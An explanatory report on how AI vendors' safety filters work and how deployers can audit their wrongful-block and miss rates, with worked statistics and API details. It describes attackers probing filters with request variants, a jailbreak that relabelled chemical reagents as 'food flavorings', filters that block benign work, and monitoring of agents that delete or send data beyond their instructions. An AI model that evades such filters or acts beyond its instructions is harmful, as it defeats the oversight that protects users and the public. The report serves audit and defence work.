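# Auditing the Error Rates of AI Safety Filters: What Vendors Can Show Customers Without Helping Attackers

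## How AI safety filters work and who can see their mistakes

A safety filter is an automatic system that checks people's requests to an AI model and the model's answers, and can intervene when either looks dangerous. It works separately from the model's own judgement. Vendors, the companies that run large AI models and sell access to them, use these filters against serious misuse, especially help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. Many of their customers are deployers, businesses and developers who use a vendor's model to build their own products, such as a tutoring app or a tool for interpreting lab results. When a filter makes a mistake, it either breaks the deployer's product for an honest user or lets dangerous help through. The deployer usually cannot tell how often either happens.

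### One request, from arrival to decision

A safety filter relies on a classifier, a trained model that sorts content as allowed or not allowed. Running a strong classifier on every request takes a lot of computing power, so vendors screen requests with a lighter check first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a two-stage design at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

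Suppose a pharmacology student asks Claude how nerve agents affect the body. As Claude processes the question and generates its answer, its network produces activations, long lists of numbers that each step of the computation passes to the next. A probe, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The formula is p = σ(w·a + b), where a is the activations, w the weights, b a constant and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words) so that one odd word does not trigger it. It adds very little computation because the model already produces the activations. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues put the figure at about 377,000 operations per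 token, compared with some 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

If the probe's score stays low, the student gets an answer and never learns that it was checked. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the question and answer together. Anthropic's earlier filter examined them separately, and attackers exploited that, for instance by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings" in its answer. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and the combined score determines whether the student's answer continues.

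The probe can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, compares this to escalating a case to a manager. In December 2025, Anthropic tried the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, in which the filter ran alongside the live service but its verdicts had no effect. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal, so roughly 109 of every 110 escalated exchanges were cleared.

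OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also uses layers, but it sorts conversations by topic first. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity. A "safety reasoner", a model trained for the purpose, then determines whether a response falls into a high-risk category. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, classifiers that read activations can also pause an answer while a separate check runs. If the check finds no harm, the answer resumes and the user sees only a delay.

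Vendors choose where to set the threshold, and they do not aim for the fewest possible mistakes. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign. The company calls this band of requests a safety margin, and blocking it reduces the amount of harmful content that gets through. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

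### What happens when the filter acts

The simplest intervention is to decline the request and return no answer. A filter can also trigger a fallback, in which a less capable model answers the blocked request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for users, describes fallback as the default in the company's own apps, but deployers who reach the model through the API, the interface that lets one program call another, have to switch it on. A filter can also stop an answer in the middle, because the classifiers keep running while the model writes. Developers should discard the partial answer, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. All of these are blocks, meaning interventions by the filter that keep the requested model from answering. A fallback counts as a block even though the user gets an answer, because that answer comes from a different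 model.

Some interventions don't produce a blocked request that can be counted. When an account reaches certain risk thresholds, OpenAI escalates it to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and may then apply stricter blocking to the account, suspend it or ban it. Because one deployer's account can carry the traffic of thousands of people, OpenAI lets deployers attach an identifier for each end user, so that it can act against one person instead of the whole account. A vendor can also weaken the model's answer without telling the user. Anthropic at first did this for some requests about building frontier AI models, then told Fortune (2026) that it would make the intervention visible.

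In a model refusal, the model itself declines in the text of its answer because of how its developers trained it, and the filter does nothing. A model refusal and a filter block can look identical to a user, but software can tell them apart, at least on Anthropic's API. Anthropic uses the word "refusal" for both, but according to its *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal by a classifier carries a machine-readable marker, while one that the model writes arrives as ordinary text. A deployer who counts every "I can't help with that" as a block will overstate the filter's errors and send the vendor complaints about the wrong component.

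The two layers also back each other up, so the model may still refuse a dangerous request that gets past the filter. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model by itself refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

### Who can see what

The vendor sees the most because it has the scores from every stage and the verdicts for all its customers. If it keeps the data, it can also search for patterns that no single request reveals. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic retains data from these models for 30 days. The stated aims are to catch new attacks, detect abuse spread over several requests, and reduce false positives.

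The vendor often doesn't know the purpose of a request. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own network, types much the same things as a criminal would. In a post on its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic attributes the difference to context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The text of a request doesn't reliably show either, and anyone can claim to have permission. Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

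By contrast, a deployer that sells software to hospital laboratories knows who its users are and what their jobs involve, so it can often recognise a blocked question about a toxin as routine. But it sees only its own traffic and the filter's final decisions, with at best a broad label for the kind of harm. The vendor keeps the scores and the threshold. If blocks double in a week, the deployer cannot check other deployers' traffic to find out whether its own prompts or the filter caused the increase.

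End users see even less. Anthropic's own apps show a notice that the model has switched and a label naming the model that answered. In a deployer's product, users see whatever the deployer decides to show. A block may also confuse them, because Anthropic says its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

An attacker is usually also a customer or end user, and sees what any other customer or end user sees. Attackers use this access for probing, which means sending many variants of a request and noting which ones get through. Vendors do keep the most informative signals from attackers. When OpenAI had outside specialists attack the GPT-5.6 safeguards, it gave them live classifier labels and the safety reasoner's written reasoning, neither of which a real attacker would have. But anything a vendor adds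 to its ordinary responses to help honest deployers also reaches every attacker with an account.

### Four outcomes and four rates

Judging whether a block is right or wrong requires a policy that states which content is allowed and which is forbidden. Under a given policy, each request has one of four outcomes. In a hypothetical month, a filter inspects 1,000,000 requests, 200 of which the policy forbids.

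| | Forbidden by the policy (200) | Allowed by the policy (999,800) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 190 correct blocks | 500 wrongful blocks |
| Filter lets through | 10 misses | 999,300 correct passes |

Statisticians call a wrongful block a false positive and a miss a false negative. Four rates can be calculated from the table, and people often confuse them.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
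| Block rate | all blocks ÷ all requests | 690 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.069% |
| False positive rate | wrongful blocks ÷ allowed requests | 500 ÷ 999,800 = 0.05% |
| Wrongful share of blocks | wrongful blocks ÷ all blocks | 500 ÷ 690 = 72% |
| Miss rate | misses ÷ forbidden requests | 10 ÷ 200 = 5% |

A filter can have a low false positive rate even when most of its blocks are mistakes. Suppose that in one month a filter receives almost a million allowed requests and 200 forbidden ones. If it wrongly blocks one in 2,000 allowed requests and catches 95% of forbidden ones, it makes about 500 wrongful blocks and 190 correct ones. The vendor could truthfully announce the one-in-2,000 rate, and a deployer who reviewed every block would also be right to complain that nearly three in four were mistakes.

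The mix of traffic therefore drives the wrongful share as much as the quality of the filter does. If r is the fraction of requests that the policy forbids, f the false positive rate and m the miss rate, then

wrongful share of blocks = f(1 − r) ÷ [f(1 − r) + (1 − m)r].

Even if the filter stays the same, the wrongful share of its blocks changes with r. With 20,000 forbidden requests in the million, the filter would make 19,000 correct blocks and 490 wrongful ones, a wrongful share of 2.5%. With only 20 forbidden requests, it would make 19 correct blocks and about 500 wrongful ones, a share of 96%. Below roughly 526 forbidden requests per million, most blocks are wrongful. Real attempts at catastrophic misuse are presumably very rare, so even a good filter for it should have a high wrongful share, and a high share is weak evidence that a filter is bad.

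Even careful organisations mix up these rates. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused, which is a block rate. In its summary of the same work, Anthropic calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would be a false positive rate. Because there are so few forbidden requests, the two rates are close and the slip changes little in practice, but neither measures the wrongful share.

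The rates also differ in what it takes to measure them. Anyone with a log can count the 690 blocks, but somebody has to judge each one against the policy to find that 500 were wrongful. The 10 misses are unmarked among the 999,310 requests that the filter let through.

### Why a vendor's average does not settle the matter for a deployer

Suppose one company that makes software for biology laboratories sent 10,000 of the million requests. The policy allowed all of them, but the filter blocked 300, which accounted for 300 of the 500 wrongful blocks. The company's false positive rate would be 3%, sixty times the average, while the rate for all other customers would be about 0.02%. The vendor's figure of 0.05% would be correct overall but not for either group.

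Something like this happened with Fable 5. Anthropic said at launch that the model's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but later said it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A study aid for medical students would have had a much larger share of its queries blocked than a travel app.

Vendors also change filters while deployers are using them. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier in response to a reported bypass, and acknowledged that it would flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In August it retrained its biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic announced both changes, but deployers can't count on always being told. Anthropic cautions that its classifiers "might change over time", and the details it documents for a blocked request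 include a category of harm but no classifier version number. A filter change can therefore cause a model to block a request it previously accepted, without anything in the response showing that the filter has changed.

A deployer that had logged its own blocks through that summer could have dated both shifts and measured their effect on its users. The announcements gave only the words "more often" for coding and an average across Anthropic's own products for biology.

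## Deciding what counts as a wrongful block or a miss

The hypothetical month had exactly 500 wrongful blocks because the example assumed a policy that settled every case. With real logs, someone has to choose the policy, the unit to count (such as single requests or whole sessions), and the judge who applies the policy to each case. Two competent auditors who make different choices will report different rates for the same filter in the same month.

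### Three standards

One possible standard is what the vendor intends to block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". This standard helps an engineer check whether the classifier works as intended, but it is a weaker check on the vendor, which can make a wrongful block count as correct by deciding to block more.

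The vendor's intention can also be hard to determine. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds every customer, permits security testing that the system's owner has authorised. Fable's filter blocks penetration testing anyway, and Anthropic notes in the policy that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". An auditor will call a blocked, authorised test wrongful if the standard is the contract, but correct if the standard is what the filter is meant to block. The filter's target also changes between versions. Fable 5's filter was meant to stop searches for software flaws that other models couldn't find. In September 2026 Fable 5.1 began to allow searches for flaws in source code, though not in compiled programs. Blocking a search of source code could therefore be correct in August and wrongful a month later.

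A second standard is the deployer's own rules. Software for hospital laboratories has to answer questions about toxins, and a tutoring app for children has to refuse many requests that the vendor allows. This is the right standard for a deployer deciding whether the filter suits its product, but it works badly for counting misses, because the vendor did not design the filter to catch everything a children's app forbids.

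The third standard is whether the answer would have caused harm. This is what people ultimately care about, but nobody can observe what a blocked answer would have led to, so reviewers have to estimate it. The estimate depends on what else the person could have used. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw before any other tool would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it today gives them nothing because every scanner detects it.

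Whether a filter's failure to block something counts as a miss can depend on the standard used, as it did in a dispute in June 2026. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on the model. Anthropic then found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. This was a miss by the filter's own settings, since it let through something it was set to stop, but hardly a miss when judged by harm, since other models could provide the same help.

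### Anthropic's four categories

Cybersecurity is a good area for testing the standards because in July 2026 Anthropic published an unusually detailed list of what Fable 5's filter should and shouldn't block.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
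| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging | Allow |

An activity is "dual use" if both attackers and defenders do it. The categories rank activities by how much more they help one side than the other. Defenders routinely do even some of the prohibited activities, such as evading detection software, when they test their own systems. Anthropic forbids these activities because they can do so much damage and are common in real attacks.

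The scheme doesn't settle every case. A request to find a flaw is low-risk if other models or tools can already find it and high-risk if they can't, so a reviewer needs to know what rival models can do that month. In July, Anthropic listed reverse engineering of malware as benign, but its *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October, warns general users that the company's classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. An auditor has to decide whether such an interruption is a known mistake or a change of policy. The categories that filters target also depend on the model. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the filters on Opus and Sonnet target only prohibited and high-risk use.

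### The same 200 blocks under each standard

Suppose 200 of the 690 blocks in the hypothetical month affected one deployer, which sells a coding assistant to corporate security teams. Reviewers sort the blocked requests into 30 prohibited, 50 high-risk, 70 low-risk and 50 benign.

Under the vendor's policy, blocks in the top two categories are correct and the rest are wrongful. The deployer's rules allow authorised testing and, according to the deployer's records, 40 of the 50 high-risk requests came from people testing their own employer's systems. The rules also ban using the tool to identify private individuals, which was the purpose of 10 of the low-risk requests. For the harm standard, the reviewers estimate that 30 answers would have given real help to someone with bad intentions: 20 in the prohibited category, 7 in the high-risk and 3 in the low-risk.

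| Category | Blocks | Wrongful by vendor's policy | Wrongful by deployer's rules | Wrongful by estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| High-risk dual use | 50 | 0 | 40 | 43 |
| Low-risk dual use | 70 | 70 | 60 | 67 |
| Benign | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 150 | 170 |
| Wrongful share | | 60% | 75% | 85% |

All three percentages are correct, but each measures something different. The last is the least certain because it depends on guesses about people the reviewers have never met. A deployer with stricter rules than the vendor's would get a share below 60%.

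### Whether a deliberate block is an error

A vendor could object to the 60% figure because it counts all 70 low-risk blocks as wrongful, even though the vendor blocks much of that category on purpose.

There is a decent argument for the objection. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm from answering a harmful request and C the harm from blocking a harmless one. The average harm is pH from answering and (1 − p)C from blocking, so blocking does less harm when p is greater than C ÷ (C + H). If H is 100,000 times C, that threshold is about 1 in 100,000. The vendor should then block a request that is 99.9% likely to be harmless, and would do so again with the same information. Anthropic adds that this margin helps protect against weak jailbreaks, since a trick that gets slightly past the filter may reach only content that was probably harmless anyway.

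A decision to block can be reasonable even if the content wasn't forbidden. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* recounts that in June 2026 a writer for the newsletter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the filter passed the question to a weaker model. The person asking loses the stronger model's answer whether or not the vendor planned the block.

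The excuse also has no clear limit, so a vendor could use it to answer any complaint by widening the margin. Counting the 70 low-risk blocks as correct lowers the wrongful share from 60% to 25%. Anthropic says that blocks of benign requests are probably part of the margin too, and counting those 50 as correct lowers the share to zero.

Anthropic has called blocks false positives even when it made them on purpose. When it explained the wider margin on Fable 5, it wrote that "these kinds of false positives" would frustrate users. It used the same term for the biology queries that it deliberately blocked at launch.

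Deliberate blocks of allowed content should therefore count as wrongful. A vendor that wants its caution recognized can report them on a separate line, since it knows where it set the threshold. The same rule must apply to misses, so if blocking a low-risk request counts as wrongful, letting it through can't count as a miss. A vendor that counts these deliberate blocks as correct must also count every request of the same kind that gets through as a miss.

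### Requests, sessions, users or tasks

The choice of unit matters most for agents, which are AI systems that work through a long job in many steps and send a new request at each step. Suppose a deployer's 10 users hold 19 chats of 5 requests each in one day and run one agent session of 405 requests. The policy allows all 500 requests, but the filter blocks one late in the agent session.

| Unit | Wrongfully blocked | Rate |
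|---|---|---|
| Request | 1 of 500 | 0.2% |
| Session | 1 of 20 | 5% |
| User | 1 of 10 | 10% |

If each session was one task and the block ended the agent's job, the deployer lost 1 task in 20, but 81% of the day's requests belonged to the task that failed. If a fallback model finished the job properly, the deployer lost none. Retries can also raise the rate per request. If the agent had sent the blocked step nine more times and been blocked each time, that rate would have risen to about 2%, with no change in the other rows.

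Long sessions are also more likely to hit a block. If each allowed request has an independent chance f of being wrongfully blocked, the chance of at least one wrongful block in a session of n requests is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At the hypothetical month's rate of 0.05%, that is about 0.25% for a 5-request chat and 18% for a 400-request agent session. Real blocks cluster around certain topics, so the true chance would be lower for most coding sessions and much higher for some.

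Published figures are in different units, and readers can't convert between them without knowing how long the sessions were. The launch figure in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is under 5% of sessions, while the figure from the shadow deployment is 0.05% of queries. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports about 55% fewer blocks on Fable 5.2 than on Fable 5.1, which could mean fewer per request, per session or per user.

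Completed tasks come closest to what a deployer sells, and Anthropic has published one such comparison. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks in fields like physics simulation and formal proof, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where its cyber safeguards intervened, and points out that none of the task areas is cybersecurity. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the gap is only about 1.8 times its standard error and its size is uncertain. Still, a rate per request would not have revealed this kind of loss in completed tasks.

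For most audits, it is best to record every request with a session and user identifier, so that all of these rates can be calculated, and to name one as the headline rate before looking at the results.

### Labelling the cases

Judges disagree about which answers are safe more than people expect. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), five language models labeled answers about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. Every pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the answers.

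Much of this comes from missing instructions, so the work should begin with a written rubric. The rubric should include the standard, the date of the policy, examples on both sides of each line, and exactly what reviewers are to judge. In a set of 350 conversations that 123 people had rated, Oesterling and colleagues found that some raters marked an exchange unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even though their task was to judge only the model's reply.

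Two reviewers then label each case separately, without knowing what the filter did. If they receive only blocked requests, they will know the filter's decision, so the auditor has to mix in requests that passed. A missing or half-finished answer also reveals a block. The simplest fix is to show reviewers only the request in every case. If the rubric covers answers too, the auditor can cut every answer to a similar length.

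Reviewers should also have a label for "undecidable from the text". A request to scan a company's network for weaknesses may come from an employee or an intruder, and without the label reviewers would have to record a guess as a judgment. How often they need it depends on the standard they apply. Anthropic's filter policy for Fable 5 forbids penetration testing by anyone, so a reviewer can apply it without knowing who is asking, but the deployer's rules in the example depend on that information.

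A third reviewer settles disputes without knowing who gave which label. The auditor keeps the original labels and notes why the two reviewers differed, because a majority vote alone would hide the reason. Oesterling and colleagues separate three causes: a reviewer misunderstood the task, the policy was unclear, or the reviewers hold different values. Better training helps with the first and a clearer policy with the second, but differing values require a deliberate decision about whose view counts.

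The original labels also allow a measure of agreement. Suppose two reviewers apply the vendor's policy to the 200 blocks.

| | Second reviewer: allowed | Second reviewer: forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: allowed | 100 | 20 |
| First reviewer: forbidden | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 170 of 200 cases, or 85%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. The first reviewer marks 60% of cases as allowed and the second 55%, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 51% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers actually filled:

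κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.69.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the third reviewer calls 20 of the 30 disputed cases allowed, the wrongful share is 60%, as in the earlier table. Other rulings could put it anywhere from 50% to 65%, and an audit should print that range.

Kappa is most useful when one label is rare, as in a search for misses. Say two reviewers read 1,000 requests that the filter let through. Each marks 10 as forbidden, but they have only 5 in common. They agree on 99% of the cases, but kappa is just 0.49, which suggests that they don't share an idea of what a miss is.

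AI models can do the labelling more cheaply, and vendors already use them. To test Fable 5.1 on defensive coding, Anthropic had a language model decide whether each session was purely defensive. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, labels drawn from five AI models that followed written rules matched human annotators' labels 81.6% of the time on average. At that rate, about 37 of the 200 labels would differ from a human's. An auditor who uses an AI judge should have people label a share of the same cases and publish how often the AI and human labels agree.

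### Context that the filter never saw

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating an intrusion into its systems. Its staff tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The vendors' filters blocked them. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that such guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model.

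Anyone who knows the circumstances would call those blocks wrongful, and log analysis and incident response are on Anthropic's benign list. A reviewer who saw only pages of attack commands might well have blocked them too. Both judgements are useful, so an audit should record one label based on the text alone and a second after the reviewer learns what the deployer knows about the user's profession and authorisation. It should also note where that knowledge came from, because a signed testing contract is better evidence than a user's own claim in the prompt.

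Keeping the labels separate lets the vendor see how to fix each kind of error. In the 200 blocks, the text of the 50 benign requests looks harmless, and a better classifier or a narrower margin could let them through. More training on text won't separate the 40 authorised tests from attacks, so the vendor would need some way to know who is asking, such as a programme that verifies professionals. If an auditor merged the two groups, the vendor might spend months retraining a classifier that was already classifying the text correctly.

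Context can also show that a correct pass was harmful. A request to summarise server logs looks harmless, so the filter should allow it. If the deployer later learns that the user had stolen the logs, the text label stays "allowed", but the second label, which accounts for context, becomes "forbidden".

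## What the main APIs tell a customer about a block

Before reviewers can label blocks, someone has to find them in the vendor's API responses. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose filters target cyberattacks and biological weapons, return little more than a label. Microsoft, Google and Amazon offer adjustable filters for content such as hate speech and violence, and most of these filters also return a rating of how severe or likely the harm is.

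### A blocked request to Claude

When Anthropic's filter blocks a request, the API still returns HTTP 200, the status code for success. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values for the response's `stop_reason` field, and `refusal` marks a block. Monitoring that only checks for errors will miss these blocks, including those in batch jobs, where a blocked item has the result "succeeded".

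A second field, `stop_details`, gives a category and a short explanation. The five named categories are `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` for help with building competing AI models, `reasoning_extraction` for prompts that ask the model to write out its internal reasoning, and `general_harms` for other parts of the usage policy. The category can also be null, which Anthropic describes as a normal, permanent value for blocks that fit no named category. The wording of the explanation isn't stable, so an auditor shouldn't group blocks by it.

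These categories are much coarser than the four in Anthropic's July list. In the security company's hypothetical month of 200 blocks, a request for ransomware and a request for debugging help would both be labeled `cyber`. The deployer can't tell from the label whether Anthropic meant to block the content, blocked it as part of the safety margin, or made a mistake.

Some responses look like blocks but aren't. Claude sometimes returns an empty answer with the stop reason `end_turn`, typically when it ends its turn after a tool has returned its results. Input that fails a validation check produces an HTTP 400 error. A deployer who counts empty or failed responses as blocks will include both. A deployer can also miss real blocks in Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents. According to Anthropic, a blocked turn there can have `end_turn` as its stop reason, and its `stop_details`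 can be null. A block with both looks like an ordinary finished turn.

The response doesn't show whether the question or the answer triggered the filter. The number of output tokens shows whether the model had started writing, but that is a weak clue, since Anthropic's stronger classifier reads the question and answer together. Anthropic also warns that if the application leaves the blocked turn in the conversation, later requests will be refused too, even if the user has moved on to something harmless.

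### Fallbacks and the turns that follow them

A deployer who switches on fallback will see fewer refusals, but the filter may be blocking just as often. The deployer can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three models. When a fallback model answers, the response normally ends with `end_turn`, like any other. The switch is recorded in two places. A fallback block, a small marker in the response's content, identifies both models and the category. The per-attempt record `usage.iterations` lists every model that tried the request and the tokens each used.

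For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends later turns in the conversation directly to the model that answered. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It avoids running a model whose answer the filter would probably block again. These later turns are harder to identify as fallbacks because no model declined them, so the responses contain no fallback block. The deployer has to check `usage.iterations` for a `fallback_message` entry with no `message` entry for the requested model.

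Suppose the security company had fallback enabled during the hypothetical month. The fallback model answered 170 of the company's 200 blocked requests. The other 30 still ended in a refusal, because the fallback model also declined or had reached its rate limit. After each of the 170 fallbacks, the user sent three more messages within the hour, and all 510 went straight to the fallback model.

| What the deployer counts | Total |
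|---|---|
| Responses with the stop reason `refusal` | 30 |
| Those, plus answers with a fallback block | 200 |
| Those, plus turns that sticky routing sent to the fallback model | 710 |

The simplest count misses 85% of the blocks. The largest total is too high because it includes 510 later turns that the requested model's filter never judged. Those turns are neither wrongful blocks nor correct passes, so they should stay out of both the numerator and the denominator of the false positive rate. They should still be included in any account of what users lost, since 680 answers came from a model that the deployer hadn't asked for.

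Counting every `fallback_message` entry as a successful fallback overstates the number of successes. If every model in the chain declines, the last one still appears as a `fallback_message` entry, so the deployer also has to check the stop reason.

Deployers can instead handle fallback in their own software with a component that Anthropic supplies, which also keeps later turns on the model that accepted the request. Those later calls go straight to the fallback model, so to notice them the deployer has to record which model the application originally requested. Agents need extra care because one turn can involve several subagents, each with its own blocks, and a fallback setting on the main request doesn't apply to model calls made inside a tool.

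### OpenAI's errors, restrictions and delays

OpenAI reports a cybersecurity block as an error with the code `cyber_policy`, but this code can mean either that the filter stopped one request or that OpenAI has suspended the customer's access.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains the rules for models that the company rates High or Critical for cyber risk. OpenAI looks for suspicious activity across most customers' traffic and may temporarily withdraw a customer's access if the activity passes certain thresholds. API requests then return the error code `cyber_policy`. Some customers have zero data retention, which means that OpenAI does not keep their requests and answers after processing. They face the same restrictions, but OpenAI may also block their individual requests with the same code, presumably because it has no stored traffic to review. Two deployers with identical users could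 therefore see different numbers of errors just because their retention terms differ.

One decision can also cause thousands of errors, so counting each error as a block can overstate the block rate. If a company sends 10,000 requests a month and OpenAI restricts its access for seven days, about 2,300 requests would fail, whatever their content. Counting each as a block gives a block rate of 23%, although OpenAI may have made only one decision about the account. The deployer should log one restriction with its start time, end time and the number of requests it stopped. An isolated error between successful requests is more likely to be a block of that particular request.

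If the deployer attaches safety identifiers, OpenAI's codes for individual end users, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. Blocks for biology and chemistry can be harsher. OpenAI says a blocked identifier gets an `identifier blocked` error on all future GPT-5 requests, and that it currently has no way to unblock the identifier. Google introduced similar identifiers for Gemini on its cloud platform in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

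OpenAI's guidance documents no marker for an answer that the company paused for an extra check and then cleared, so the only sign is a longer wait. Even the wait is a poor indication of how the filter classified the request. In an early version of a help article, written before GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, OpenAI said that after a lot of risky activity, the checks could run on every request from an account, regardless of subject. That version also quoted messages users might see, such as "This content can't be shown".

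The later version, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, leaves out the account-level rule and most of the wording. It still asks anyone reporting a mistake to include "the exact safety message you received". Deployers should save the messages they receive and dated copies of the documentation.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a separate system that looks for agents that may be misreading their instructions, for instance by deleting or sending data that the user didn't mean them to touch. If this system blocks a request before the answer starts, the API returns an HTTP 403 error with the code `misalignment_policy_violation`. These blocks need their own count because they are based on the agent's actions and don't mean that the user asked for anything forbidden.

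The system doesn't monitor requests made through OpenAI's Chat Completions API. On the Responses API, it can stop some conversations automatically but can only send alerts about others. Each alert includes request and response IDs, so the deployer can find the exchange in its own records. OpenAI's *Safety*, the technical reference for these alerts, says the reason field is null for customers with zero data retention, although some can get a generated explanation for a limited time. It also describes "safety cases", which record a warning or deactivation against an identifier, so a deployer can count actions against users. OpenAI cautions that the alerts are not a complete audit history.

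Customers can request scores from OpenAI's moderation model, which rates the input and output from 0 to 1 in categories such as harassment, self-harm and violence but doesn't block anything. It has no category for cybersecurity or biology, so customers can't use the scores to explain a `cyber_policy` error. OpenAI notes that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content, so a flag on the output doesn't prove that the model gave harmful help.

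### Filters that return ratings

Microsoft's Azure cloud service attaches its content filter's ratings, called annotations, to each response. The filter rates the prompt and the answer separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Each rating gives a severity of safe, low, medium or high and shows whether the filter blocked the content. According to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, customers can receive annotations even for categories and severity levels they have set the filter not to block.

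Annotation without blocking lets a deployer test a threshold before it affects anyone. Suppose a crime-fiction app sends 10,000 requests with the violence filter set only to annotate, and the filter rates 400 answers low, 60 medium and 10 high. Blocking medium and above would stop 70 answers, while blocking only high would stop 10. Reviewers can read the full text of the 60 medium answers, which they couldn't do if the filter had removed it, and decide whether to block answers at that level. But annotations won't reveal forbidden content that the filter rates safe.

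Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers much the same through Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters that customers configure themselves. In detect mode, a filter reports what it finds but takes no action. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends this mode for finding false positives and negatives before deployment. In its example, a violence filter set to `HIGH` strength detects content with `LOW` confidence. High strength means strict filtering, so the filter would have blocked that content outside detect mode. A log that recorded only "high" could be misread as reporting high confidence.

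AWS also provides a trace, a detailed record of what the guardrail did. AWS's *GuardrailTrace* lists an action, either `INTERVENED` or `NONE`, and separate assessments of input and output. *GuardrailTraceAssessment*, which covers a different API, includes a reason for the action and a field for the model's output. *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists counts of all guardrail calls and of those where the guardrail intervened, so deployers who only need totals can calculate an intervention rate without request logs.

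Google's signals depend on which of its two services the deployer uses. On Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which now includes the service once called Vertex AI, a blocked prompt produces a `promptFeedback` field with a reason. Google specifies that the response then contains no candidate answers. A blocked answer has a `finishReason` such as `SAFETY` and can also include ratings for the probability that the content is harmful and the severity of the harm. One example in Google's *Safety and content filters* shows a blocked answer with a probability score of about 0.95 for dangerous content but a severity score of 0.43.

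By default, though, a Google Cloud customer gets no such ratings, because the adjustable filters have been set to `OFF` since Gemini 2.5 Flash and that setting returns none. The `BLOCK_NONE` setting returns ratings without blocking, but Google restricts who can use it. A deployer without access could try `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH`, which blocks the least of the ordinary thresholds. Google's sample code shows ratings on answers that passed, so this setting should give at least a partial view of what a stricter one would stop.

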